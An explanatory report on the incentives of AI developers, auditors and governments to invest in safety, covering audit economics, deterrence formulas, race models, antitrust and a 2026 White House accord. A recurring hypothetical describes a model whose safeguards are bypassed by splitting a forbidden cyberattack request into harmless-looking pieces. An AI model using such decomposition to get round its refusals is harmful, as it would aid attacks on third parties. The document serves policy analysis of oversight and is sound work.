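# Incentives for AI Developers, Auditors and Governments to Support AI Safety

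## What developers, auditors and governments each want

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, unintended behaviour or theft of the systems themselves. Three kinds of organisation largely determine how much of this work gets done. Frontier developers, which build models at or near the limit of current capability, decide what to test and when to release. Auditors check the developers' claims from outside. Governments set rules for both and can punish those who break them. All three have good reasons to want safe AI, but they can also gain, at least for a while, by neglecting it. Research on incentives in this field examines how money, law and reputation could be arranged so that organisations benefit from being careful.

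An imaginary case helps show where these interests differ. A developer plans to release a new model next week. Its safeguards are meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, but a few engineers have found that a user can get the full answer to a forbidden request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Nobody outside the company can see this flaw. Fixing it would take two months, and a rival expects to launch in one month.

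### Developers

The best-known frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, and they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledge is voluntary.

Developers have some commercial reasons to accept outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a rigorous audit can help them find faults before they cause expensive incidents, win over cautious corporate and government customers, and provide evidence in court if harm occurs later. A reputation for responsible practices also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits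 to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few had done so, rivals almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, and in the essay's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Still, recruitment could plausibly have this effect wherever skilled staff are scarce and can choose their employer.

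Developers also have strong commercial incentives to compromise on safety, as their own leaders admit. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom" driven by these incentives. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but adds that Anthropic was winning it. He points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei called for a slowdown. The same pressure affects safety teams inside companies. Brundage and colleagues describe teams being pressed to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

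The auditor's fee hardly matters to companies of this size. The same paper estimates, very roughly, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Delay matters more. In the imaginary case, two months of repairs would give the rival a month alone on the market.

### Auditors

Some auditors are non-profits and others are commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Established assurance firms, which already check companies' cybersecurity for a fee, are entering the same market.

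An auditor depends on its credibility, and its main selfish reason to be careful is that a missed disaster could destroy that credibility. This incentive sometimes visibly works. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research and endorsed the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. But the review also included a finding unfavorable to Anthropic: METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

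An auditor that the client chooses and pays may soften a finding to keep the client, a conflict that has troubled other industries for decades. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded the think tank AVERI to promote frontier audits, worries in *The Launch of AVERI* that auditors will turn out large numbers of low-grade reports to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Commercial audit firms also have a stake in the rules. When Desai (2026) criticised a "giant loophole" in the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, the article disclosed that Desai's firm sells the accredited assurance services under discussion. The criticism may well be right, but such a firm gains from almost any rule that makes accredited audits compulsory.

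Non-profit evaluators have no shareholders, but they still need the developer's goodwill to get access, and sometimes its money, as Brundage and colleagues observe. Some also face suspicion that they will exaggerate danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people think AI could cause a catastrophe.

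What an auditor sells also depends on what "audit" means, and people use the word loosely. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An *audit* is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified outside party, which then gives assurance that the company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. They add that auditing frontier AI requires deep access to non-public information. *Certification* is the formal statement that a system or company has met a standard. It normally rests on an audit and should remain valid only while the conditions it was based on still hold.

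An evaluation of the flawed model might consist of sending it ten thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals. The model could score very well, because none of the requests came in pieces. An auditor would also read the internal bug reports, interview the engineers, and compare both with the company's public claims. A certificate based on the evaluation alone would be worth little, but a customer might not know how it differs from one based on an audit. The accord does not settle which of the two developers should use, since by Anthropic's account the signatories pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Krywko also points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. A developer can therefore buy an evaluation, which is cheaper, and still gain much of the reputation that an audit would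 bring.

### Governments

"Government" covers several bodies with different jobs. Legislatures pass laws, as California's did in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state now implements the act will matter well beyond California. Regulators enforce such laws. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models. These institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

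Governments benefit from AI safety because it means fewer disasters for them to answer for and makes the public more willing to use the technology. They also have a security motive. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for hardening public and private computer systems against external threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

The same order aims to promote innovation and cut burdensome regulation, and that aim has mostly come first in American policy. The White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with a statement in which the president calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. When the accord with the developers followed, Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice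 president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that believes it is racing China has much the same reason to hurry as a company racing its competitors.

Testing institutes must compete with developers' high salaries to recruit specialists, and a government can save money by not doing the work. Prevention also brings little political reward, since people rarely thank legislators for accidents that did not happen. The United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than a hundred people. Brundage and colleagues find that this was one of several cases in which serious oversight came after people had died.

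### Why a known flaw can still reach the public

All of this can happen without anyone meaning harm. Economists have names for the ways sensible people pursuing their own interests can produce a bad result, and the flawed model illustrates several of them.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a decision, so that the decider leaves it out of the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two-month delay would cost the developer $100 million. The flaw has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $50 billion of damage, an expected harm of $500 million. Lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear a tenth of the damage, or $50 million in expectation. Releasing now saves $100 million at an expected private cost of $50 million, so the developer releases, although the expected cost to everyone together is $500 million. In general, let *D*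 be the cost of delay, *p* the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *s* the share that the developer bears. Interests conflict whenever

*s* × *p* × *H* < *D* < *p* × *H*.

This leaves out what users lose by waiting, which a full account would include and which would narrow the range. Penalties and liability raise the left-hand side. Externalities can also be benefits. If the developer repairs the flaw and publishes the method, its rivals get the method free, so the developer has a reason to spend less on such work than it is worth to the industry.

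*Information asymmetry* means that one party to a transaction knows something important that the other doesn't. For example, a developer's engineers may know about a flaw in their model while customers see only reassuring test results. This also hurts careful competitors, because they must pay for safeguards while a careless company can make the same claims for less. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careless company has the advantage, a problem called *adverse selection*.

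An auditor can narrow this gap without closing it for everybody. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with extensive access to private data. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which makes the auditor's own incentives important.

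*Moral hazard* arises when someone who is protected against a loss takes less care to avoid it, and the party providing the protection cannot easily watch. The developer might repair the flaw, pass its audit and buy insurance, then loosen the new safeguard a month later because customers complain that it blocks legitimate work. The insurer would then bear part of the risk, and the certificate would still describe the old version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want certificates to lapse automatically when a system changes materially. Auditors present the same hazard, because an auditor that loses nothing by missing a flaw can easily save money by cutting the last and most tedious week of checking.

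A *principal-agent problem* occurs when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Frontier AI involves a chain of these problems. Voters rely on officials, officials rely on auditors, and a company's board relies on managers who may have promised investors a launch date. Auditors are in an especially awkward position because they serve two principals. The public needs to know about the flaws they find, but the developer, which pays them and gives them access, would prefer to be told privately.

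### Standards, incentives and evidence

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires all three. Standards are detailed, mutually agreed definitions of what is safe and secure enough. Incentives give the leading developers a reason to comply. Brundage most favors federal fines in the United States, but also lists insurance terms, government and company purchasing rules, investors' checks and consumer ratings. Evidence shows others that a developer is complying. It can come from the company's own disclosures, outside assessment, or employees who are legally protected when they report wrongdoing.

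Without standards, an auditor who finds a flaw has no agreed threshold to judge it against. The developer can reply that all safeguards fail sometimes, and a fine would look arbitrary. If there are standards and evidence but no incentives, the developer can still release the model even if everyone knows it falls short. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage described a similar situation, in which companies wrote their own rules and nobody forced them to work with outside experts.

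Without evidence of whether developers are complying, fines do not deter breaches, and a developer that does comply cannot prove it. Its rivals then assume it is cheating and feel entitled to cheat too. Brundage thinks this kind of suspicion is already driving companies to cut corners.

The framework is a useful checklist, though Brundage does not present it as complete. It assumes, for instance, that technical methods for making models safe exist. It also covers only incentives for developers. Someone must write the standards, gather the evidence and collect the fines, and the framework does not by itself explain why auditors and governments would do those jobs well.

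### Who pays, who reports and who can punish

Commercial auditors get their money mainly from developers, and many non-profit auditors get theirs from donors. AVERI's funders include foundations, individuals and an AI insurance company. Taxpayers fund the testing institutes. Reports tend to go to whoever provides the money and access. An auditor usually reports to the developer first, and the contract determines what anyone else may read. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of one review in 2026, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions.

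Developers, auditors and governments have unequal power to punish one another. A government can fine a developer if the law allows it, as the European Union's AI Act does, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation if it set up an accreditation system. A developer can punish an auditor immediately by hiring a different one. An auditor can punish a developer only through publicity, and only if its contract allows that. Voters can remove a government, but usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

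Because of these links, fixing one actor's incentives may achieve little. If a legislature only sets an enormous fine for releasing a model with a known flaw, the deterrent effect depends on the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, and an auditor who defers to the developer keeps that probability close to zero. The fine may even make things worse, since it gives the developer more reason to choose such an auditor and engineers more reason not to write the flaw down. If auditors instead become incorruptible and nothing else changes, they will report the flaw clearly, but a developer with no legal duty to act on the report could still release the model.

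Private demand could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage told Kahn that corporate buyers, insurers and investors might insist on audits, and they would want honest ones wherever the losses would be their own. A bank that buys the flawed model has good reason to care whether it will delete the bank's files, but much less reason to pay to find out whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital. Governments are hardest to replace when the harm falls on third parties, but they have their own weaknesses. A government that relies on developers for its facts knows little more about the model than customers do. If it values growth or a lead over China more than preventing an accident that may never happen, it can leave a good law unenforced or succumb to regulatory capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

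## When safety pays for a developer

A developer deciding whether to skip a safety step can compare what it gains by skipping with what it expects to lose if someone finds out. Call the gain *G*, the probability of detection *q* and the sanction *F*. Skipping the step brings in *G* for certain and costs *F* with probability *q*, so on average it is worth *G* − *qF*. A breach does not pay when

*q* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *q*.

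The *deterrence condition* is that the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the developer gains by skipping a step. If the gain is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the sanction must exceed $100 million / 0.2 = $500 million. A fine of $150 million is larger than the gain, but it would cost the developer only $30 million on average, leaving an average profit of $70 million.

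The expected penalty for a breach is the chance of detection times the sanction, so better audits can replace larger fines. Deterring the breach would take a sanction just above $2 billion if auditors caught it 5% of the time, $200 million at 50%, and $125 million at 80%. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a deeper audit at $1 million or more. If that money raised detection from 20% to 50%, the sanction needed would fall from about $500 million to about $200 million.

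Statutes may also cap very large fines, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Fines often come late, too. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine paid five years after the breach has to be about $805 million to deter as well as $500 million paid today. All these calculations depend on the developer's own estimate of *q*, so even an excellent audit deters very little if developers believe they can fool it.

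A fine can be smaller and still deter an unsafe release if the developer also expects other losses from releasing. In the imaginary case of the flawed model, delay would cost the developer $100 million, but releasing would bring $50 million in expected losses from lawsuits and lost customers. The net gain from releasing is therefore $50 million, and with a 20% chance of detection, any fine above $250 million would be enough to cancel that gain in expectation.

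### The development race

That calculation takes the gain from carelessness as fixed, whereas in a race it depends on what rivals do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a simple model of this. Two firms compete for a large prize *B*, which they reach after *W* rounds of work, and they share a small revenue in each round along the way. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless firm pays nothing and moves *s* times faster, but it survives disaster only with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. (The letters *s* and *p* had other meanings in the previous section.)

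When the race is short, the prize dwarfs the revenue from each round, and the calculation needs only the prize. Measure each firm's earnings per round in units of *B*/*W*. Two safe firms split the prize and earn 1/2 each. Two careless firms also split it but finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *ps*/2 on average. A careless firm with a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns *ps*, while the rival gets almost nothing. With *s* = 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster, so that *p* = 0.4, the earnings are:

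| | Rival is safe | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless firm | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The firms do better as a group by both being safe if 1/2 > *ps*/2, which holds when *p* < 1/*s*, or equivalently when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/*s*.

For a single firm the comparison is different. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or careless, it weighs 1/2 + 0 against *ps* + *ps*/2. Safety wins only if 3*ps* < 1, which requires a disaster risk above 1 − 1/(3*s*). In the model, firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and the same inequality determines which strategy is likelier to spread. Between the two thresholds lies the *dilemma zone*, where society prefers safety and firms choose speed:

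1 − 1/*s* < disaster risk < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When skipping safety lets a firm develop AI 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), carelessness spreads at disaster risks from about 33% to 78%, even though firms would do better if they were all safe. When Han and colleagues simulated 100 firms, carelessness took over at a disaster risk of 60%, but safe behaviour prevailed at 90% because the risk alone was enough to deter carelessness.

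The dilemma also changes as the risk rises within the zone. Up to a risk of about 67%, a firm earns more by being careless whatever its rival does, so a promise to be careful is worth little unless someone punishes those who break it. Between 67% and 78%, a firm would prefer to be careful if it were sure its rival would be too, so trustworthy evidence about the rival might be enough without a fine.

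More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the upper edge of the zone rises from 78% to 94%, because at least one team is more likely to cut corners and win.

The model includes a crude form of regulation, in which a careless firm that is caught loses its revenue for that round. In a short race, this penalty has no effect on either threshold. That is consistent with the deterrence condition, because the simulations set the prize at 10,000 and the revenue per round at 4, which makes the penalty tiny compared with the gain. If a careless firm that was caught lost the entire prize instead, a detection rate of about 45% would make safety the better choice in the example above.

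The model counts only the racing firms as "society" and measures welfare by their average payoff, so the percentages don't estimate how much risk the public should accept. An extension in which a disaster also hurts the careless firm's rival doesn't change the thresholds for short races, and it still leaves out people outside the race. Counting their losses would lower the bottom threshold, perhaps by a lot, because outsiders could lose far more in a disaster than the developer stands to win. For long races, the paper concludes that firms can be too careful. With its standard payoffs and no detection, carelessness is better for the group until the disaster risk passes 50%. One reason is that precautions in this case cost a safe firm half of what it earns each round.

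In the follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) worry that punishing all risk-taking would suppress useful innovation where the danger is low, and that regulators cannot tell in advance how risky a new technology is. They propose binding pledges instead. Firms may decline to commit, and only those that commit and then cut corners face a penalty, which slows them down. A firm willing to commit behaves safely only if its rival commits too, so a firm that refuses cannot exploit a careful rival. In the model, this produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without discouraging speed where risks are low. The result is a good argument for backing voluntary pledges with penalties, but a weaker one for exempting developers that refuse to pledge, since they remain free to endanger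 outsiders.

### Developers and the firms that build on their models

Most businesses that use a frontier model did not build it. A travel agency, for example, might rent one to answer customers' questions, and if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy (2026) uses this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* to introduce an economic model of one provider selling to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. The firms bear the losses from accidents, and the provider benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge.

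A firm's total safety level is *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for the firm's particular task. More data reduce accidents, but with diminishing returns. Each firm therefore has a target level, *k*ₘ, at which further training stops being worth its cost, and it adds whatever is needed to reach it:

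*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and win customers from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), $4 of every $7 that a firm gains by cutting its accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits. The industry gains only $3, so firms acting together would spend less on safety. But more rivals also mean thinner profits and less money for safety, and Tsoy finds that total safety investment can fall as competition grows.

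The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it must share the gain with each of them when negotiating fees. If it keeps half the gain, charges by subscription, and has ρ = 0.5, it invests only about a quarter of what would maximise everyone's combined profit, as long as the firms are still adding their own training. The firms would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

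Larger fines for accidents make safety training more valuable to the firms and generally increase it, but they also reduce profits and may slow adoption. Auditing the firms against a minimum safety level raises safety only if they would otherwise fall below it. If regulators audit the provider and the required level is modest, the provider does more safety training and the firms do correspondingly less, so the final products are no safer, although the total cost may fall. The products become safer only if the requirement takes the provider past the firms' own target, and a very strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market.

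Subsidies avoid the loss of profit but need public money. When firms are still adding their own training, subsidizing them raises the final level of safety, whereas subsidizing the provider mostly replaces money the firms would have spent. A subsidy to the provider could still solve the firms' collective-action problem, and Tsoy suggests funding part of it by taxing the companies that benefit.

The model covers frequent, smaller failures such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as training data grow. It excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement, with well-designed audits and sufficiently large fines already in place. The result that competition encourages safety is therefore little evidence of how competition affects flaws that could enable a major cyberattack.

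#### Why weak regulation might backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests in performance and safety, and a specialist company that improves the product further. The two share the revenue. In this model, a safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no requirement would.

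In the simplest example, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally and have identical costs. Without regulation, each invests 0.25 units in safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4, the product's safety falls to 0.4, even though it would have exceeded the requirement without regulation. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 by itself to sell it. The developer's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect.

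Requirements on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff from it rises to 0.25. Neither company would have made the extra investment alone, for fear that the other would take advantage. Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur across a broad class of cases with quadratic costs, where each additional unit of investment costs more than the last.

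Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. Bargaining alone is unlikely to explain it, since backfiring still occurred when Laufer and colleagues let the companies negotiate their revenue shares. The crucial difference seems to be how the downstream company responds when the developer does less.

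In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. If the developer cuts safety by 0.1, the final product is 0.1 less safe and earns less, which discourages the cut. A legal minimum forces the specialist to make up the difference, so the developer no longer loses earnings by cutting safety. In Tsoy's model, firms make up the difference even without a legal minimum, because they train until they reach their target. A minimum below that target doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

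The more realistic assumption probably varies by company. A bank with a strict internal standard may keep testing until the AI model passes, while a small business with one engineer may do a week of checks whichever model it has bought. Regulators can avoid reducing safety without knowing which assumption is right. In both papers' models, a requirement on the original developer does not reduce final safety, and the danger in Laufer and colleagues' model comes from setting the downstream minimum at or below what companies already achieve.

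### Paying for safety

As well as penalising carelessness, a government could make care profitable. The obvious way is to subsidise safety research, but a developer may have planned to do that research anyway. If it had budgeted $100 million and the government now pays half, the developer can do the same safety work and spend the $50 million it saves on developing AI faster.

A subsidy that depends on certification avoids some of this waste. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares three policies in a model of competing developers. The first subsidises only safety research. The second subsidises all of a developer's spending, provided an outside auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold. The third penalises developers that miss the threshold. All three promote safety better than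 cheap computing power that developers can use as they like, but the two threshold policies can be much more effective than the research subsidy, in both cost and safety.

The payment has to depend on the safety a developer will achieve after receiving it. Rewarding companies for a good safety record could make them less careful afterwards and lead rivals that received nothing to take more risks. Developers might even welcome penalties, because in a situation like the dilemma zone, each would accept a heavy fine for its own carelessness if the same fine restrained everyone else.

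Certification payments still depend on good auditing. Let *R* be the reward for a certificate. A careful developer collects *R*. A careless one collects *G* from cutting corners, and also collects *R* whenever the auditor misses the problem, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Being careful pays more only if

*q* × *R* > *G*.

The same deterrence condition applies when a reward replaces a fine. With a 20% chance of detection, a reward would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh a gain of $100 million. Rewards and fines can also be combined, since deterrence depends on their sum. The important difference is that taxpayers have to fund a subsidy for every certified developer, whereas a fine that deters successfully is rarely collected. An auditor who approves a spending plan in January also needs some way of checking in June that the developer followed it.

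Customers can reward developers for safety without government funding. In Tsoy's model, they pay higher fees for safer AI because it saves them money on accidents. However, they have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people.

Public procurement could fill part of that gap, because a government has reasons to care about strangers. It could buy only from developers that pass a specified audit. If a contract would bring in $250 million of profit and the audit detected carelessness half the time, a careless developer would lose an expected $125 million, more than the $100 million it might gain. At 20% detection, the expected loss would be only $50 million, and the developer would skimp on safety.

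The terms of such a contract matter as much as its value. If they cover only the version the government buys, a developer can supply a carefully tested model to a ministry while selling a riskier one to everybody else. The threat to buy elsewhere must also be believable. An agency that depends on one company's model, or thinks only that model is good enough, will find it hard to switch to another supplier when an audit goes badly. Procurement also gives a government no leverage over a developer that doesn't want its business.

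### Joint restraint and antitrust law

Rival developers could also agree to be careful together. In the imaginary case, waiting two months is expensive mainly because a competitor will launch first. If both companies agreed to wait, the cost of delay might fall from $100 million to $30 million. Repairing the flaw would then cost less than the $50 million the developer expects to lose by launching with it, and no fine would be necessary.

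Companies could also make the same kind of agreement to protect their profits. Customers would wait longer for better products, and developers could keep charging for old ones. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for this reason. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They filed in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

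The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This pressure is the problem that the race model describes. The plaintiffs object to private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But a developer in the dilemma zone loses by slowing down alone, so being free to do so is of limited use to it.

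Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety rules and antitrust protection.

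Antitrust specialists are mostly against an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The most common answer was that it does not, but that official guidance would help. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a planned arrangement. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

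Developers may be able to do much joint work without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave developers more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for detecting cyberattacks is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date, since it need not limit what anyone sells. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance as the way to limit the pace of development. If all developers must meet the same legal requirement before release, they do not have to agree on anything with one another.

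## Voluntary pledges and legal duties to be audited

A government that wants frontier developers audited can either persuade them to promise audits or require audits by law. In 2026, the White House obtained a pledge from six companies, and Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement.

### Why a company might keep a pledge

A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge pays no fine. It risks its reputation with customers, recruits and investors, and it may provoke legislators into passing the law that the pledge was supposed to make unnecessary. These two losses can take the place of the fine in the deterrence condition. Let *V* be the business a developer loses if its breach becomes public, *L* the cost to it of a new law, and *a* the amount by which the breach raises the chance of that law. Keeping the pledge pays when

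*q* × (*V* + *a* × *L*) > *G*.

In the case of the flawed model, launching on time was worth a net $50 million to the developer. Suppose that being caught breaking a pledge would cost it a further $100 million in business and make a law that would cost it $1 billion ten percentage points more likely. Its expected loss if caught is then $100 million + 0.1 × $1 billion = $200 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $40 million, which is less than the $50 million gain, so the developer breaks the pledge. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $60 million, so it keeps the pledge.

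The threat of a later law deters a company from breaking its pledge only if the company's conduct affects whether the law passes. If legislators will never act, or have already decided to act, *a* is zero and the threat has no effect. The law would also burden the whole industry, so a company that breaks its word bears only part of the burden it provokes, and its careful rivals bear the rest.

AI companies do seem to fear new laws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May 2026 people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". By September the threat of federal legislation looked weak. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that President Trump opposed it and Congress was at an impasse. Developers worried about new laws now have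 more reason to watch the states.

A legal duty replaces these uncertain losses with sanctions that an official can impose. The law specifies which companies it covers, what they must do and by when. The official need not prove that a model was dangerous or hurt anyone, because missing the deadline is itself a breach. If the law also requires companies to publish their audits, any journalist can see when one is missing.

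### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, SpaceX's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with one page for signatures.

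The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems.
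2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. The White House then published them in a statement, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review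 its compliance.

The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems partly right, because a company that has no auditor in January will have missed a specific date, which is more embarrassing than being slow to carry out a general promise. But the dates mostly concern hiring and planning, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report a year later.

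The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. It requires independence without defining it, so a company could plausibly choose a large accounting firm, a small non-profit or a consultancy that already works for it. These would have very different skills and conflicts of interest. The four commitments also do not include publishing the assessor's reports, which go to a committee of the company's own board.

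The assessor's task is narrow too, because it is only to report whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. In the imaginary case, the developer might have designed its safeguard only to refuse forbidden requests that arrive in one piece. If the safeguard always did that, an assessor could truthfully report that it operates as intended while users continued to get forbidden answers a piece at a time. The minimum standards due in January might close this gap, but the companies will write them. An auditor hired on time may also spend the first month without a standard to audit against.

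Breaking these promises carries no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. On the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models.

The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to act, because it polices deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its audits to customers without holding them could be a target. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, according to Stan. However, a deception complaint would have to show that the company misled people. Quietly hiring a weak auditor would probably not be enough, because the accord contains no promise of a strong one.

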